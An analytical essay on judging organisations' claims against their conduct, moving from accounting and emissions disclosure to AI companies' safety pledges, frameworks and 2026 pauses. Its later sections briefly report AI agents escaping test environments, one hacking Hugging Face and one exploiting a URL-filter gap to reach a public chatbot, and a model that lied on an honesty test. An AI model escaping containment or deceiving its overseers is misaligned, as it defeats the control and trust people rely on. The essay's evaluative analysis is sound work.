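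Other accountants doubt that the pattern shows manipulation. To compare large and small companies, Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's profit by its market value. Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 that this creates part of the gap, because investors put a lower value on a company with a small loss than on one with an equally small profit, and dividing by a smaller number moves the loss further from zero. They also argued that the usual databases leave out some loss-making companies. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson pointed to taxes, which shrink profits towards zero more than they shrink losses. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna looked for the accounting adjustments that managers would have used, and found about as many among companies with small losses as among those with small profits.

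Burgstahler and Chuk replied in 2015 that scaling and missing companies don't explain the pattern. In the same year, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported that it had disappeared after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American executives personally answerable for their companies' accounts. That timing is hard to explain by statistics alone, since the effect of dividing by market value didn't change in 2002. Managers probably caused some of the bunching, but the estimate of 30% to 44% is much less certain than the satellite comparisons.

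Bunching of results just past a threshold is a useful warning sign, because an evaluator can look for it without access to internal records. Auditors' pollution reports from the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, clustered just under the legal limit. A result that barely passes deserves a larger discount than one that passes comfortably, since a small distortion could have produced it.

### What companies leave out

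A company can also mislead people with correct figures. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (published in 2016 with Zhou as a third author), Marquis and Toffel studied this in 4,750 public companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They used Trucost's estimates of how much of each pollutant a company releases and how much damage that pollutant does. They measured *selective disclosure* as the share of relevant pollutants that a company reports, minus the share of its total damage that the reported pollutants cause.

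In one example, a railway company looks more open than it is. It publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants, or 81%, but those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage. Its score is 0.81 minus 0.51, or 0.30. A company that reported only its worst pollutants would have a negative score.

The average score was −0.10, so the typical company leaned slightly towards reporting its more harmful pollution. This is some of the better evidence that voluntary disclosure can be representative, but it is weaker than it looks. Greenhouse gases cause most of the damage in industries such as cement and steel, so a cement producer that reports only its greenhouse gases gets a low score.

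Marquis and Toffel expected scrutiny to discourage selective disclosure, and several of their results fit. Companies that did more environmental damage, and so attracted more attention, were less selective, as were companies listed on a foreign stock exchange. The number of environmental groups in a company's home country made no difference on average, but the heavier polluters were even less selective in countries with many such groups.

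Trucost estimated the damage largely from each company's revenue and the averages for its industries, so a company that was unusually clean or dirty for its industry could get the wrong score. The score also relies on published figures being correct, and a company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything.

Companies can omit whole targets from their reports, as well as pollutants. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu traced 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 reported success, 88 reported failure, and 320 stopped mentioning the target before reporting any outcome. The Finnish airline Finnair, for example, didn't mention its old target in its 2020 accounts and had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News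 Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Some of the silent companies had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate outcomes for some silent companies from their published emissions, and 63% of those would have missed their targets. If the same share applies to all 320 silent companies, the number that missed rises from 88 to about 290, or from 8% of the sample to 28%.

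The same figures give a rough likelihood ratio for silence:

| | Missed the target | Met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the outcome | 88 | 633 |
| Went silent | about 202 | about 118 |
| Share that went silent | 70% | 16% |

Silence was about 4.4 times as common among companies that missed their targets as among those that met them, close to the ratio of 5 assumed for the invented companies in the first worked example. The main weakness of the data is that companies reported their own results to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures, and this calculation assumes the 633 reported successes were real. Jiang and colleagues did confirm that companies reporting failure had cut their emissions less than those reporting success.

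Only three of the 88 failures got any press coverage, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found that failures were not generally followed by a significant fall in share prices or environmental ratings, even though companies' press coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they announced their targets. Share prices did fall at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, whose failures made headlines, by about 6% and 4% relative to what overall market movements would predict. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that the public may punish companies for admitting failures while overlooking failures that go undisclosed.

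Rules requiring environmental disclosure didn't solve this. In countries that had them, 34% of companies let their targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to succeed may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have claimed successes they hadn't achieved. Either way, an evaluator has to keep a list of old promises, because few companies will bring up the ones they dropped. That list is getting longer. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

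### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, committing them to "deliver value" to employees, communities and everyone else with a stake in their firms. Unlike an emissions target, which has a number and a date, the statement included no measure of success.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the companies that signed with others weighted to match them in size, profitability and other respects. It used penalties from more than 50 federal agencies as an outside record. In 2018 and 2020, the companies that signed were 21 percentage points more likely than the others to have broken a federal rule in a given year. They were also more likely to have broken environmental and labour laws, and their records didn't improve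 relative to the others' after they signed.

Penalties are an imperfect measure of conduct because agencies don't catch every violation, and a company with many workplaces has more chances to break a rule and more inspectors visiting it. Matching companies on size only partly corrects for this. The follow-up was also short, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. The study is good evidence that signing wasn't a sign of better conduct, but weaker evidence that it was a sign of worse conduct.

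Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, studied the same statement and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used ratings of companies' environmental and social performance from Refinitiv, a financial data firm. Companies that signed the statement had higher ratings in most areas when they signed, and their ratings for treatment of employees and communities later improved. These companies were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

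Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found the higher ratings but don't trust them. In their earlier work, such ratings rose with how much a company disclosed about itself but were unrelated to its emissions or its record of violations. If so, the ratings are partly self-reports, and companies that talk more about their values would be expected to get better ones. Dammann and Lawrence answer that even critics of these ratings praise Refinitiv for relying on objective measures. The penalties seem the better test, because a company can't reduce them by publishing more. The departures from Russia are also independent of the companies' publicity, but they show only a small difference in one unusual situation.

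Dammann and Lawrence also argue that signing is a costly signal, because an executive who signs without meaning it is more likely to break the promise later and be publicly shamed. This argument has the form of Spence's condition, but the signal works only if people can recognise a broken promise. The wording here is so broad that almost any conduct is compatible with it, so the expected shame is small for both sincere and insincere executives.

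More specific statements may be better evidence of what a company does. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite Chava, Du and Malakar (2021), who found that companies that discussed environmental topics on investor calls later released fewer toxic chemicals. One reason may be that executives on these calls are often answering analysts' questions, so they have less control over the subject than in a public statement.

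### Exaggerated claims about AI

Companies have similar reasons to overstate their use of AI. Investors pay more for companies that use it, the term has no fixed meaning, and outsiders can rarely tell whether software or a person did the work. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. The founder had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers overseas did this by hand, and the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

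If the prosecutors are right, the gap in the Nate case is as large as possible. It came to light through internal company records, much as Exxon's internal climate forecasts later allowed researchers to check its public statements. Evaluators can't use cases like these to estimate how common exaggeration is, because regulators pick the worst offenders they can find. An estimate would take something like the satellite studies, in which researchers sample companies without regard to suspicion and measure what their software does without relying on the companies' own data.

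## AI companies' safety statements compared with their conduct

Researchers who study AI companies' safety promises can score every company that signed a particular pledge, rather than picking companies they already suspect. Avoiding the companies' own data is much harder, because most safety work happens where outsiders can't see it. Much of the evidence these studies use for a company's conduct is therefore the company's own published account of it.

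### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), to publish reports on what the models can do, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

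Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, compared with about half if they had answered at random, so the answers depended a good deal on judgement. The whole team discussed the answers on which the two disagreed.

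The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
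| Working on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 17% average for protecting weights counts the software company Palantir as scoring zero, but the detailed results give Palantir all three points. Using that score would raise the average to 23%, which would still be the lowest of the eight.

Wang and colleagues marked part of a promise "yes" if they found a company document showing that the company had kept it, and "no" if they didn't find one. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company that had excellent security but never described it would get zero for protecting weights, the same as a company that left its weights unguarded.

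Suppose 12 of the 16 companies (the 12 is invented) have a programme for catching employees who try to steal model weights. If Palantir's score was zero, only Anthropic had published that it had one. Of the 15 companies that had not, 11 would have a programme, so a company's silence lowers the probability that it has one only from 75% to 73%. Silence about the 2020 climate targets was much more informative because most companies that met their targets announced it.

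In the commitment on public reporting, however, the companies did promise to publish. Only five of the 16 had published the results of safety evaluations. That is fairly direct evidence of broken promises, although the commitments covered only models more powerful than those that existed when the companies signed, and some companies may not have released such a model.

High scores can also mislead. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images, so they received full credit for marking such content without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 got a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations,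 although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what any company did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to what they promised.

### Election pledges

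In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord on deceptive AI-generated content in elections. One of its eight commitments was to be open with the public about what the companies were doing. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, praised the accord when the companies signed it. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) followed up on what the companies later reported.

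About 85% of the companies gave some information to Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center that December. More companies may have responded to Warner because a senator can cause them more trouble than a research institute can. But he also asked first, and before the American election rather than after it.

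Companies that responded addressed an average of 66% of the commitments. The Brennan Center accepted their claims without checking them, so even its best rating means only that a company said it had kept a commitment.

Some of the claims were much easier to check than others. Google reported giving €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers, which the fund could confirm or deny. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform. X's claim deserves a larger discount than Google's because a company with no safety teams could easily make it.

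### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including news reports and a survey of the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts considered 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

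| Company | Overall grade | Score | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Every company that completed the survey ranks above every company that didn't. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, as disclosure theory predicts. Answering may also raise a company's grade, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. But Z.ai completed the survey and Alibaba Cloud didn't, and their scores are almost identical, so answering alone probably doesn't raise a score much.

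The institute reports that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, meaning that their leaders' reassuring public statements don't match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on proposed laws. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. The finding depends on the experts' judgement of what counts as a mismatch. An executive could care a great deal about safety and still oppose a bill that seems badly written.

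Its finding about pledges to pause is firmer, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds, regardless of what competitors did. All four have since weakened or dropped that promise, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors do. The companies gave up little by promising a pause while their models were far from the thresholds. An evaluator should therefore discount a pledge more heavily when the company can rewrite it before keeping it would require a sacrifice.

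The institute has interests of its own, since it campaigns for AI regulation and for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Poor grades help its case for regulation, as good grades would help the companies' case against it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release for the previous edition, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". Axios points out that several of the panel's experts are also known for their concerns about advanced AI.

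A stricter panel would lower every company's grade, and a more lenient one might raise Anthropic's C+ to a B, but neither would change the order. The ranking therefore needs a smaller discount than the grades. A bias against one kind of company would be harder to correct for. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

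### Changed and broken policies

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for occasions when an AI company changed or apparently broke its safety policy. Gallagher describes several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had lied 49% of the time. A result just under the limit is a reason for suspicion, but one case doesn't establish a pattern.

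Google's case is less clear. In February 2026, it updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documents, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. If Google did carry out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise without giving outsiders a way to verify it.

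The Midas Project benefits from catching companies breaking their safety commitments, but its accusations rest mainly on published documents, so readers can check them without trusting it. The cases don't show how often companies break their commitments, because nobody keeps a matching list of the times a company followed an inconvenient rule and delayed a product.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

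OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning it might be able to automate serious cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in its Preparedness Framework that it would require safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of models with this rating. These safeguards are meant to protect against a model deceiving OpenAI's staff or sabotaging their research while they are using it.

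OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitored employees' use of the model and could review the model's activity but not stop it as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that its framework requires. It added in a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

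The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, a new California law that requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and that the model had completed its full testing and governance process. They added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

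The dispute over the wording concerns a table in which OpenAI lists each danger threshold, its risks and the safeguards it requires. The row for High cybersecurity includes the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in the risks column, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. In OpenAI's defence, the safeguards presumably exist to address the risks listed beside them, and the only risk in that row that comes from the model itself involves autonomy.

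Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. In a separate table, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response whenever a model with long-range autonomy is rated High in any category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to this, beyond making a potential response mandatory. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording didn't look ambiguous. (Encode's president sits on the panel for the AI Safety Index, so the two sets of critics aren't entirely separate.)

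Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence works only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as the TerminalBench benchmark. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier and less capable model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. This is some evidence for the critics' view, but it falls short of long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which can include tricking people where an attack requires it.

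OpenAI also treated missing evidence differently for cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, even though it had no proof of it. It had no proof of long-range autonomy either, but it proceeded as if the model lacked it. The same caution about autonomy would have triggered the safeguards.

The note about ambiguous wording is weak evidence of what OpenAI originally meant. A company would have published such a note whether it had always intended the narrower rule and noticed the confusion, or had discovered just before a launch that it couldn't meet the broader one. The note would have been better evidence if OpenAI had published it before it had a model to which the rule might apply. The admission about monitoring is much more credible, since it gave OpenAI's critics most of their case.

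The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show what the older model could do.

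Nolan also asked OpenAI whether the models had reached its "Critical" level, at which the company must halt further development under the framework. OpenAI didn't answer but promised to publish a technical report after a review. Johnston thought the models had reached that level on a plain reading of the definition, but he conceded that the wording leaves room for argument because it requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels".

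In February, the California attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI over the July attack and others like it. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading and that the company failed to follow its own policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

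### Why companies revise promises and withhold information

A company may have good reasons to revise a safety policy. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it said that it was releasing models more often and needed faster testing methods, and that it had learned from a year of using the old version. Competition can also make a promise less effective. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If one company pauses and the others continue, the pause may do little for public safety, and the company may lose its influence over the field.

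Some revisions make a policy stricter. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The number of policy changes is therefore a poor measure of whether policies have become weaker.

Strict rules can also make a company's self-reports less reliable. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company loosened in February 2026. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the stricter the consequence, the more a company gains by finding that its model falls below the threshold, and the more an evaluator should discount that finding. OpenAI made such a finding when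 it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

Companies also have reasons to stay silent. Describing in detail how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and a company may not be free to publish what it has shared with a government. Wang and colleagues accept both points but note that at least one company had met each of the three requirements on weight security using public documents alone, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. Anthropic, for instance, could say that it had a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how to evade it.

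### Raising a score by publishing more

Wang and colleagues write that companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". They consider this fair to the companies, but it also makes the scores easy to raise. A company that answers 16 of the 30 questions successfully scores 53%. If it already does six more of the things it promised and then describes them on its website, its score rises to 73%, level with Microsoft's, without any change in its conduct.

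In that example the higher score is the more accurate one. But if another company publishes the same six descriptions and doesn't do what they say, a scorer who reads only company documents will still give both companies 73%. The AI Safety Index can sometimes catch this because its experts also look at outside evidence. For example, they found Meta's written whistleblower policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

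The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would require a real change, such as removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override their Safety Advisory Group. Other suggestions mostly concern documents, and Mistral and the three Chinese companies could improve their grades by publishing a safety framework. The Chinese companies could also publicise a whistleblowing policy.

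None of these studies shows that an AI company has improved its score just by producing documents. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that corporate responsibility ratings rise with disclosure but not with better conduct, which suggests that the same could happen with AI companies' scores. Larger companies have more staff to write policies, which may partly explain why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' study. The forum has also published guidance, partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments.

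Still, a document that a company publishes to please a scorer can be useful later. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published it and a candid account of its monitoring. DeepSeek has no published framework, so nobody can accuse it of breaking one. Secretive companies therefore look better than they should on a list of violations, but worse on a scorecard that rewards publication.

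A company could do well on both its safety statements and its conduct by publishing a framework too vague to violate. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

Evaluators can give more weight to evidence that a company can't produce by itself. In Wang and colleagues' study, all 16 companies earned the point for belonging to a safety forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

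## Costly actions and legally binding statements by AI companies

AI companies sometimes give up time or money for safety, and some of their statements could lead to fines or lawsuits if false. Both should be harder for a careless company to copy than a promise that requires no sacrifice and carries no legal risk. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal, which differ mainly in when the sender bears the cost.

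| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from the brief | How a careless company might send it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | Promising to test AI models | Promise, and hope the occasion never comes |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Building large testing facilities | Build them for commercial reasons |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Verifying AI systems year after year | Stop paying when attention moves on |
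| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Making models easier to interpret | Expect a profit |

CSET counts a signal as costly if the sender would suffer a political, reputational or financial loss by backing down. Spence's separating condition is stricter, because the loss must also be greater for a careless company than for a careful one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also considers how hard it would be to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

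### The delayed release of Claude

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET's brief treats the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because it avoided setting off the kind of rush that followed ChatGPT and Anthropic gave up customers and revenue for as long as it waited.

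The strength of a costly signal depends on the cost the company expected when it decided. Anthropic's delay turned out to be very expensive, since ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world. But in 2022 few people knew how much the public would want a chatbot, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview. Anthropic was also about a year old, with a small staff and no experience running a consumer product, so a careless company in its position might have waited too.

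Anthropic did not publicly explain its delay in releasing Claude until March 2023, when the model came out. Outsiders therefore have mostly the company's word that Claude was ready earlier and that Anthropic held it back out of caution. I would put the likelihood ratio only a little above one.

Anthropic's later conduct further weakens the signal from its restraint in 2022, which was poor evidence of what the company would do once restraint became expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, recalls that many people came away from conversations about Anthropic believing that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concedes that the company may never have strictly promised this, but points out that its models are now plainly at the frontier.

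Anthropic held back a model again in April 2026. According to *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. This is better evidence than the first delay, because by 2026 Anthropic knew what a leading model could earn. Still, a careless company might also have hesitated to sell a tool that could make it responsible for many break-ins.

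### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an attempt to constrain the company's future decisions. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it had to pause.

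The promise had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was close to causing a catastrophe. Under the second version's broader exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

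Any company can publish such a policy and give up almost nothing until a model reaches a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, says that a company that adopted the policy only to look good would probably abandon it as soon as following it became difficult. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, so having one does little to distinguish the careful companies from the rest.

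Anthropic's actions under the policy are more informative. In May 2025 it switched on its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It did so without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. Building the classifiers was a sunk cost, and running them is an instalment cost, because they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate customers. A company that wanted to save money could have used the doubt as a reason to wait. The main alternative explanation is fear of scandal, which would also motivate a careless company. Anthropic (2026) notes that some other developers have since introduced similar classifiers.

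#### The February 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It turned its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not necessarily follow if other companies did not. In return, it promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards.

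Karnofsky first defends the change by pointing to the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach within two years. At those thresholds, the policy seemed to demand protection against hackers working for governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible".

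Karnofsky also didn't expect a pause to persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but it also couldn't show that the risk was high, even nine months after switching on the ASL-3 safeguards and with a large laboratory trial under way. He thought that if one company stopped on evidence like that, others would see it as raising a false alarm and carry on.

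Karnofsky also wanted to relieve the pressure on staff to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold with burdensome consequences. This pressure can make a company's report much weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of companies whose models are below a threshold say so. If crossing it leads only to a published report, 30% of companies whose models are above it also say "below", whether from poor tests or wishful thinking. If crossing it leads to a pause, 70% do. The likelihood ratio of "below" is about 3.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. An evaluator who was 60% confident that a model was below the threshold would become 83% confident after a report of "below" in the first case, but only 67% confident in the second.

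The drawback of removing the threat of a pause is that a more honest report of danger no longer obliges the company to do anything about it. Williams and Freund report that under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The revised policy keeps only a higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

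#### The argument about trust

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise, and thinks that admitting it early was much better than waiting until the day of a launch. But he objects that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He also quotes a public post by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who argued that Anthropic had used the policy to recruit people worried about safety and to dismiss its critics.

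Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed for revision and that people had read too much into it. Drake Thomas, a colleague of his at Anthropic, partly disagrees. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas wrote that much of the early text and many employees' statements, including his own, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. This admission against interest largely settles what impression Anthropic gave.

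Karnofsky and Mowshowitz still disagree about the anger companies face when they weaken a policy. Karnofsky regrets that people treat any weakening as dishonourable, because this discourages companies from correcting mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that this anger was what enforced the commitments. A company binds itself by making it painful to back down, so if critics forgave every well-argued revision, nothing would hold the company to its word. He says "intending" would now be more accurate than "committed".

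Anthropic's old promise may have been a bad one, but breaking it still shows how much damage to its reputation the company will accept to avoid something worse. The revision brought hostile headlines and some lasting distrust, but the damage seems to have been bearable, since investors bought more than $81 billion of Anthropic's shares nine months later.

Mowshowitz also said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic later paused for an extended period and the pause significantly hurt the company.

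### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI's pause followed an accident on 20 September, during a training task in which one of its AI agents was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and attacked its own system to look for others. The pause ended on 1 October.

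Stopping this work on its best models, even for several days, was probably expensive for OpenAI. But a careless company might have stopped too, because another escape during a known security failure would have been very hard to defend to a court or a customer. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI also gave that attack as one of its reasons for an earlier slowdown, which it announced in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

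Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI will no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training. This later change may turn out to be the better signal, because it hinders every new training run, including those long after the public has forgotten the accident.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. If that is right, the explanation that best fits OpenAI's pause does not apply to Anthropic's delay.

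In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that somebody inside would expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but an employee might not find it easy to tell a real delay from a convenient gap in the schedule. Anthropic's plan for its computers as it stood in October would settle the question, but outsiders don't have it.

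#### What the delay cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

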